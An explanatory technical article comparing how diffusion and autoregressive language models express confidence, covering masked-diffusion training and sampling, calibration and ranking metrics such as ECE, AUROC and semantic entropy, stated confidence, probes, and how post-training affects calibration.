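# Uncertainty in diffusion language models and autoregressive language models

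## How the two kinds of model write text, and how confidence is judged

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes by using those probabilities to choose tokens. Most language models now in use are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model instead starts with masks or random tokens and turns them into finished text over repeated denoising steps, using context on both sides of each position. Both kinds of model produce fluent statements that are false, and a user might hope to spot these by looking at the model's probabilities. The question is whether a diffusion model's probabilities carry more information about its reliability than an autoregressive model's do.

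### Next-token prediction

The chain rule of probability turns the probability of a whole text into a product. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$,

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}).$$

An autoregressive model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything to its left. If the tokens in a three-token answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the model gives the whole answer a probability of 0.36. This decomposition is exact, so any error in the 0.36 comes from the network's predictions.

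During training, the network reads real text, and a causal attention mask stops each position from using later ones. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the true next tokens. To generate text, the network computes a probability distribution over its vocabulary, the decoder picks a token and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two drawbacks of autoregressive generation in their survey *Discrete Diffusion Models*. First, generating $L$ tokens takes $L$ sequential passes. Second, each token becomes context for everything after it and stays in place unless a separate correction procedure changes it. The model can write "that was wrong" three lines later and start over, but the faulty line remains in the context for its next prediction.

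### Masked diffusion

The commonest diffusion language models use masks as their noise. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, applied the recipe at scale with LLaDA, a model of 8 billion parameters. For each training text $x_0$, the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then replaces each token with a mask symbol M with probability $t$, independently of the others. A rate of 0.1 leaves a text with a few holes in it, and a rate of 0.95 leaves a few scattered words. The network receives the damaged text $x_t$ and predicts the original token at every mask at once. It has no causal attention mask, so the words after a hole inform the prediction as well as the words before it. The loss is

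$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in S} -\ln p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of masked positions in $x_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training texts, masking rates and random choices of masks. The weight $1/t$ compensates for there being fewer tokens to predict when masking is light. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a masking rate of $t = 0.1$ masks about 100 tokens, each with a weight of 10, while a rate of $t = 0.9$ masks about 900, each with a weight of about 1.1.

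Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, describe masked diffusion training as training on a vast number of token orders at once, including left to right. The loss is only an upper bound on the average negative log-probability of real text under the model. An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of a finished answer in one pass, whereas a masked diffusion model gives a bound, estimated by averaging over many random maskings. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, regard the resulting numbers as unreliable estimates of a text's likelihood. There are several other candidate measures of such a model's confidence.

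Generation reverses the masking process. The sampler (the procedure that turns the network's predictions into text) starts with a fully masked response after the prompt, with the response length and number of steps chosen in advance. At each step, the network produces a distribution for every masked position, and the sampler keeps some of the predicted tokens and masks the rest again. In Nie and colleagues' scheme, a step from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$ remasks, on average, a fraction $s/t$ of the tokens predicted at that step. With four equal steps, a 200-token response therefore has on average 150 masks after the first step, then 100, then 50, then none.

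In principle the sampler should choose at random which predictions to keep, but most samplers keep the ones with the highest probability. Keeping a token is called committing it. The token replaces the mask at its position, and later steps use it as context. Suppose four masks remain, the best guesses for them have probabilities of 0.97, 0.60, 0.88 and 0.41, and the sampler commits two tokens per step. It fills the first and third positions and runs the network again. With those tokens in place, the probability of the guess at the second position might rise to 0.90, or the guess might change to a different word. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists two other common ways to score a position: the gap in probability between its two most likely tokens, and the entropy of its distribution, which is zero when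 one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

A diffusion language model chooses which position to commit next, a choice that autoregressive decoding doesn't involve. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) starts from this difference. An inflated probability misleads the reader of any model's answer, but in a diffusion model it can also change the answer, because the sampler uses confidence to choose positions. It can commit a bad guess early and then condition the rest of the text on it.

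The word "remasking" covers two different operations, which matters for claims that diffusion models correct themselves. LLaDA's standard sampler remasks only predictions made in the current step and keeps the tokens it has already committed. Other samplers can also remask tokens from earlier steps. Jeon and colleagues use this second kind of remasking to search for solutions to logic puzzles and scheduling problems, undoing parts of a candidate solution when it looks unpromising. They keep the LLaDA checkpoint fixed, so the ability to revise depends at least as much on the sampler as on the network.

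Parallel prediction can produce tokens that don't fit together, because within one step the network predicts each position without access to the tokens the sampler is choosing at the others. If a two-word gap could hold "New York" or "Los Angeles", the sampler may write "New Angeles", since each word is plausible in its own position. Committing only a few tokens at a time reduces this risk but requires more steps.

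To generate a long text, the sampler divides the response into blocks, denoises the first one completely, freezes it, and moves on to the next. Context from both sides is then available only inside the current block, and everything earlier is fixed, like the prefix of an autoregressive model. An autoregressive model is the special case in which each block is one token long. In this sense the two families are the ends of a scale, and several of the larger diffusion models fall in between.

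### The models

Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and found that it performed about as well as LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model that Meta trained on 15 trillion. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, instead started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and trained it further on 580 billion tokens with masks. An autoregressive network uses its internal state at one position to predict the token at the next, and Dream keeps that offset so that the old weights remain useful. It also replaces the single weight $1/t$ in the training loss with a separate weight for each mask, which depends on how many visible tokens are nearby. Dream and Qwen2.5 are convenient to compare because they share an architecture and a starting point, though not their later training.

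The computation needed for training explains the borrowing. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite estimates that masked diffusion needs up to 16 times the computation of autoregressive training to reach the same loss when the model sees each text only once. In their own experiments, on small models and scarce data, diffusion models did better when the data was repeated many times. With 100 million distinct tokens, diffusion models were still improving after 500 passes over the data, while autoregressive models did best at about 50 and then began to overfit.

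*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled conversion up to 100 billion parameters, turning two autoregressive models into diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. Bie and colleagues raised the block length from 1 token to 4,096, trained for a long stretch on whole sequences, then reduced the block length again. They ran the finished models with blocks of 32. The larger model averaged 73.2 over 47 benchmarks, against 73.6 for the autoregressive Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. At each step, the sampler commits every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, set at 0.95 in the evaluation. If too few tokens qualify, it commits a fixed number of the most likely ones. To speed up generation by having more tokens exceed the threshold at each step, Bie and colleagues added a loss term that lowers the entropy of predictions that are already correct. A probability of 0.95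 from a model trained this way may not mean a 95% chance of being right.

DiffusionGemma, which Google released on June 10, 2026, according to O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, has no mask token at all. Its noise consists of random tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), by the DiffusionGemma Team at Google DeepMind, describes a model of 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token, converted from the autoregressive Gemma 4. It denoises a "canvas" of 256 tokens at a time:

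1. The sampler fills the canvas with random tokens, and the network predicts a clean token for every position.
2. The sampler accepts predictions in order of rising entropy until their summed entropy uses up a small budget (0.1), and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else.
3. The cycle repeats up to 48 times. It ends early once the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the network's best guesses have not changed since the step before.

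Because any token can turn into any other, a token that the sampler accepted at one step can still change at the next. Earlier canvases stay frozen. The average run takes about 12 steps, or about 20 tokens per pass, with somewhat lower quality than Gemma 4 itself. The report also describes an intermediate version of the model, limited to 48 steps, that often fell into repeating the same tokens. Its entropy then collapsed, so the model was most certain when its output was plainly broken, and the stopping rule treated that output as converged. Further training removed the loops.

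*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) introduced iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked model trained from scratch that beats both LLaDA and Dream on average. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presented Sigma, which has 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions. Sigma adds Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent tokens, so its intermediate states are noisy vectors rather than tokens.

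### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be right on average but useless for telling good answers from bad ones. It can also rank good answers above bad ones while being too high or too low overall. Different measures detect these two faults.

Calibration concerns the level. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $q$, a fraction $q$ is correct:

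$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q.$$

As *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering* notes, a model can meet this condition and still hallucinate. It only has to be wrong as often as its confidence implies. The usual measure of the departure from calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin $b$ by the number $n_b$ of answers in it:

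$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(b) - \mathrm{confidence}(b)\bigr|.$$

The ideal expected calibration error is zero. To compute it, *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), for instance, uses 15 bins of equal width. The same paper reports the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The Brier score needs no bins. It gets worse when confidence is miscalibrated and also when confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a bad score alone doesn't show which problem is present.

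AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking ability as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

Ranking matters most for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. A risk-coverage curve describes the trade. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, risk is the error rate among those answers, and the curve plots one against the other as the threshold moves. The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, makes a similar comparison with a single number and also works for graded quality, such as the score of a translation. It drops the least certain answers one after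 another and tracks the average quality of those that remain. With $A$ for the area under that curve,

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

so that 0 matches dropping answers at random and 1 matches dropping the worst ones first.

A model can have either fault without the other. For example, suppose model A gets six of ten questions right, each with confidence 0.95, and four wrong, each with confidence 0.90. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold of 0.93 would remove all the errors. Yet the ECE, with 15 bins, is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. Model B also gets six of ten right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.60. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

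| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (0.95 when right, 0.90 when wrong) | 0.39 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Model B (always 0.60) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model A after temperature scaling with T = 5 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 1 |

ECE depends on how the confidence scores are binned. If 0.90 and 0.95 fell into the same bin, Model A's ECE would be 0.33 instead of 0.39, because its overconfidence on the wrong answers and slight underconfidence on the right ones would partly cancel.

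The last row of the table shows the standard repair. Temperature scaling replaces a confidence $c$ with

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c},$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the inverse of the logit. One chooses the single number $T$ on a set of questions with known answers. A $T$ above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes it towards 0 or 1. With $T = 5$, Model A's 0.95 becomes 0.64 and its 0.90 becomes 0.61. The level now fits an accuracy of 60%, and the order is as it was. Nothing comparable can help Model B, whose ten equal scores stay equal whatever the value of $T$. For this reason *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a study of confidence in diffusion language models, treats the distinction as crucial: simple arithmetic can mend calibration, but it cannot reorder the answers. (The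 "temperature" that samplers apply while they write is a different setting. It sharpens or flattens the distribution over tokens and so can change the text itself.)

### Why denoising might give better uncertainty

Three features of denoising give grounds to expect more from its probabilities than from those of next-token prediction.

A diffusion model can use the text on both sides of a gap to judge what belongs there. In the sentence "The treaty, signed in ____, ended the war that had begun in 1914," an autoregressive model has to assign a probability to the missing year before it reaches "1914", whereas a diffusion model can use the whole sentence. Jeon and colleagues argue that training on arbitrary gaps gives a model "a more global sense of uncertainty", because its predictions at all the open positions together reflect how well a partial answer can still be completed. They argue that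 next-token predictions offer no direct equivalent.

Yuan and colleagues count the ability to correct early mistakes among the main attractions of diffusion. If a sampler can return to a token that later text has made implausible, it may fix errors that an autoregressive model would keep to the end. A token that survives several rounds of revision has been rechecked in a way that an autoregressive token never is, so high confidence in it should be more reliable.

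Denoising also produces intermediate guesses. Vazhentsev and colleagues propose to estimate uncertainty from the denoising trajectory, the sequence of partial texts and token distributions between the blank response and the finished one. The best guess at a position may settle at once or keep changing, and an early draft may differ in meaning from the final answer. In a masked diffusion model, if the sampler commits a token at the fortieth step of its block, the model has already made 39 guesses at that position. An autoregressive model computes only one distribution for each token, so one usually has to generate several answers to see how much they vary.

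## Confidence in autoregressive models

A user can measure an autoregressive model's confidence in an answer in several ways: compute a score from the token probabilities, sample several answers and see how many agree, ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, or train a small classifier on the network's internal activations. These scores can differ widely for the same model on the same questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the best classifier reached 0.84. Whether a diffusion model beats this autoregressive model could therefore depend on which score the experimenter picks.

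### Token probabilities

The cheapest score is the product of the token probabilities, which the model has already computed while writing. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so its probability serves directly as the confidence. Longer answers are harder to score. Each extra token lowers the product, so a long correct sentence can score below a short wrong one. The usual remedy is the geometric mean of the token probabilities,

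$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\ln p_\theta(x^i \mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})\right).$$

For the earlier three-token answer with a probability of 0.36, the geometric mean is 0.71. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) notes that this correction has little theoretical justification, since it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. The correction can also hide an error. If nine routine words each have a probability of 0.99 and the one date in the sentence has 0.30, the geometric mean is still 0.88.

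Token probabilities also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", and so look uncertain about a question it always gets right.

Even when the wording is fixed, calibration depends on how confidence is calculated. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, had models choose among candidate completions of factual statements, such as the country where a person died. They computed the log-probability of each completed statement and rescaled these into probabilities that sum to 1. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the calibration error was 0.086 when confidence was the probability of the top candidate and 0.040 when it was the gap between the top two. Averaging over five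 paraphrases of each statement gave an error of 0.048, while an entropy score computed from the same paraphrases gave 0.433.

Kissling and colleagues ran the same test on BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, which learn by filling in masked words and so resemble very small masked diffusion models. By the top-candidate score, all of them had larger calibration errors (0.400 to 0.585) than any of the next-token models (0.077 to 0.395). Size explains part of this, since the masked models had at most 561 million parameters, but OPT-350M, a next-token model in the same size range, had an error of only 0.265. The scoring also differs. A masked model gives no exact probability for a sentence, so the researchers had to mask the sentence piece by piece and add up the results. Still, the comparison suggests that context on both sides is not enough by itself for good calibration.

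### Agreement among samples

Self-consistency measures a model's confidence by sampling it several times, say ten, and taking the share of samples that agree with the most common answer. If the model gives the same answer every time, most of its probability must lie on that answer. The method requires a rule for when two answers are the same, which is easy to write for the final number in an arithmetic problem and hard to write for sentences.

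Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with sentences. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers $s$ to a question $x$.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges entailment in both directions.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $C$, and compute the entropy over clusters instead of over individual answers.

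$$p(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} p(s \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\,\ln p(C \mid x).$$

In their example, a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the two correct answers gives clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

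The estimate includes only the clusters that appear in the sample, so it rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. A discrete version instead counts how many samples fall into each cluster, which also works when token probabilities are unavailable. If ten samples split 7–3, the discrete entropy is 0.61, and if they split 7–2–1, it is 0.80, while self-consistency is 0.7 in both cases. Self-consistency is already on a scale from 0 to 1, so one can check its calibration directly, but semantic entropy only ranks answers and must first be converted into a probability.

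*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) compared scores over 30 combinations of models and tasks, using ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the token sequences without clustering. The models were of the LLaMA 2 generation, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the limitations the paper described still apply. Sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer. Clustering can also make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which produced a report of uncertainty where there was none. Most importantly, agreement between samples detects errors that vary from sample to sample, so a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all ten samples and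 get the highest possible confidence score.

### Stated confidence

One can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "fairly likely". This takes one pass and works through any commercial interface. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and takes the probability of the token "true" as the confidence.

Small models tend to state the same confidence for almost every answer. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 trivia questions, with preregistered hypotheses and thresholds. On average, 91.7% of the stated confidences were 95% or higher, and two models never stated a confidence below 50%. The AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683 and depended on the few answers whose stated confidence was below the ceiling.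 Temperature scaling can't fix this. Replacing the percentage with ten verbal categories made most of the models worse, and they largely stopped answering the questions correctly. The study used one numerical prompt and always took the most likely token, so a more elaborate prompt might do better.

Results vary widely among larger models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than this, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories of question.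 GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort and 0.117 at the standard setting, and did not improve further at the high setting.

Calibration also depends on the task. In proof exercises with a five-level confidence scale, GPT-5.2 had a calibration error of only 0.008 at the top level, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Its successor GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse calibrated when it answered questions as an agent in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). In one condition, it gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5, but 83% of them were right.

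Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model's forecasts of its own success instead of its judgements of finished answers. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and then tried to resolve them. Over the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62% but it solved only 10%, for an ECE of 0.513. Choosing conjectures for their high forecasts favours those whose chances the model overestimated. The forecasts still gave some indication of which conjectures it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 with forecasts of 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. This ranking is uncertain because there were only nine successes, but the forecasts could help someone decide which problems to try first.

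Letting a model reason before it states a number can improve the number. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters 270 questions on facts and mathematics:

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 223 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
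| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 218 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

On factual questions alone, reasoning barely raised accuracy, but it raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. With longer reasoning, a separate model given only the reasoning text detected errors almost as well as the stated confidence did. Podolak and Verma concluded that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to write out alternatives before it can estimate its confidence.

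That conclusion is too strong, at least for other models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B and two other models produce the confidence number they state, by altering activations and blocking the flow of information between positions. The network gathers information from the answer's tokens, stores it at the position just after the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for a confidence. This stored signal explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't. So a model can store a usable signal after a short answer even when the number it states conveys little of that signal.

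### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier, often logistic regression, that is meant to read that signal directly from the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes for every token at each layer. To train the probe, researchers record these vectors while the model answers questions with known answers, then fit the classifier to predict from a vector whether the model's answer is right. For a new question, the probe's output is the confidence.

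In Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B, probes had AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and the token position, with the best result from the middle layer at the last token of the answer. The entropy of the model's distribution for the first token had an AUROC of 0.701. Cacioli also trained the model to state confidences that matched how often it had answered each question correctly in ten samples. This raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.774, but the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. This result was exploratory and came after the pre-registered version had failed. That version had left out the questions that the model usually got wrong, so the training data contained few examples of low confidence.

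A probe needs access to the model's internals and a set of labelled answers, and it may learn features specific to its training questions. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, a probe averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and it did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

### Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence score extracted from a model does not necessarily affect the model's behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested for such an effect by giving models the option to abstain. The models first had to answer 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and their confidence was measured as the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. They then saw the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of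 them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7%. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain.

The researchers then intervened in Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model processed 500 new questions. Without intervention, it abstained on 28.2% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. By their analysis, 67% of the effect came from probability moving between abstention and the real answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. The 67% figure calls for caution because Gemma abstains when the fifth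 option is the most probable, so a shift in that option's probability is almost the same as a change in abstention. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the researchers measured that model's confidence before abstention was available.

A model can act on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. When the intervention raised the share of questions Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, not much less often than those it gave when it was most reluctant to answer. Gemma's token confidence had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o on questions from the same benchmark. In all four models analysed, stated confidence also helped to predict abstention, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less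 well than token probabilities did.

Models also follow explicit confidence thresholds only loosely. GPT-4o, when prompted to answer only above a given confidence, abstained half the time at a threshold of 46% even though its measured confidence was 80%.

### What post-training changes

A base model learns only to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, first on example answers and then usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that this later training made them less so.

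Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of when base models are calibrated. If a base model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer to certain questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from it would reduce the training loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce the loss. They assume, with partial proofs, that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. To make such an adjustment, the network has to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token. It can do this when asked for the capital of France, but usually not for a problem that takes a page of reasoning. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so the argument no longer applies to models trained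 with it.

Their experiments fit this account. In more than 650 evaluations, they sampled 50 answers per question and measured confidence as the share of answers in the largest cluster. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one trained only on example answers were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

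Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the training from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and computed the ECE from the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no chat format | ECE, tuned, with chat format |
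|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Most of the damage to calibration comes from post-training. Its extent varies so much between model families that knowing a model is autoregressive is little guide to its calibration. The tuned Llama 3.1 70B is about as well calibrated as the base Gemma 3 27B, while the tuned Gemma 3 4B has almost four times their error. Qwen3 4B has an ECE of 0.04 or 0.24 depending on the version, so a comparison with a diffusion model depends on which version is used. The table covers only the level of confidence. Post-training may distort that level but still leave a good ranking, as GPT-4o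 suggests: its probabilities needed a scaling temperature of 4.1, but its AUROC was 0.90.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears in the user's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True) and 27 with verbal categories. Moving the answer into the user's turn before asking for the model's confidence reduced calibration error without retraining.

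Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the usual way to train reasoning models, can raise confidence further. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-8B and found that confidence rose during training, while calibration error on competition mathematics rose from 0.312 to 0.362. One likely reason is how answers are scored. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model always does at least as well by guessing.

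A different reward can instead improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward and improved calibration on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reserved two special tokens and trained the model so that their relative probability matched the chance that its answer was correct, alongside the usual training for right answers. This improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and coding.

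## What counts as confidence in a diffusion model

An autoregressive model computes the probability of its answer while generating it. A masked diffusion model also computes token probabilities at every step, but multiplying them doesn't simply give the probability of the answer, because the network predicts each masked position separately.

The chain rule works in any order, so uncovering an answer one token at a time and multiplying the probabilities gives a probability for the whole answer. A perfectly trained network would give the same product in every order, but a real one may not, because its design doesn't force its predictions for different maskings to agree. A ten-token answer has 3,628,800 possible orders. The sampler also usually commits several tokens per step, which breaks the chain rule, and it chooses positions by confidence instead of at random. If it always takes the most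 likely token, it writes the same answer every time, whatever probability the network would assign to it.

Researchers therefore use substitutes, and a small example shows how they differ. Suppose a prompt asks for a city, and the model considers the two-token answers "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely and every other answer impossible. When both positions are masked, the network gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each at the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each at the second. Once either token is visible, the other is certain. The true probability of "New York" is therefore 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and the true probability of "New Angeles" is 0.

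| Score | Extra passes | "New York" | "New Angeles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo bound, converted to a probability | one per random draw | 0.5 | 0 |
| Commitment confidence, one token per step | none | 0.5, then 1.0 | cannot occur |
| Commitment confidence, both tokens in one step | none | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Final-pass confidence | one | 1.0 and 1.0 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Leave-one-out confidence | one per token | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 and 0 |

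### The Monte Carlo bound

The substitute with the best theoretical basis reuses the training loss. Nie and colleagues proposed it for LLaDA, and Vazhentsev and colleagues call it the Monte Carlo masked negative log-likelihood, or MCNLL. A Monte Carlo method estimates an average from random draws. For a finished answer $x$ of $L$ tokens, each draw has four steps:

1. Pick a number of masks $l$ at random between 1 and $L$.
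2. Mask $l$ randomly chosen tokens of the answer and leave the prompt intact.
3. Run the network and add up the negative log-probabilities of the original tokens at the masks.
4. Multiply the sum by $L/l$, to make up for the tokens that stayed visible.

The score is the average over $K$ draws,

$$\mathrm{MCNLL}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L}{l_k}\sum_{i \in S_k} -\ln p_\theta(x^i \mid x_{(k)}),$$

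where $S_k$ is the set of masked positions in draw $k$ and $x_{(k)}$ is the answer with those positions masked. A high value means high uncertainty.

For "New York", $l$ is 1 or 2 with equal chance. With two masks, the weight is 1 and each token contributes $-\ln 0.5$, for a total of $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. With one mask, the weight is 2, but the hidden token is certain and contributes nothing. The average is

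$$\frac{0 + 2\ln 2}{2} = \ln 2,$$

which is exactly $-\ln 0.5$, the negative log of the true probability.

The match is exact because this ideal model gives the same product in both orders. In general, the expected MCNLL is the average, over all orders, of the negative log of the chain-rule product. Suppose the model were slightly inconsistent and assigned "York" a probability of 0.8 given "New", but still assigned "New" a probability of 1.0 given "York". The product would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 when uncovering from left to right and 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 from right to left. A sampler that chose its order at random would write "New York" with probability 0.45, whose negative log is 0.799. The expected MCNLL is slightly higher, at 0.805. It can never be lower, so it is an upper bound on the negative log-probability.

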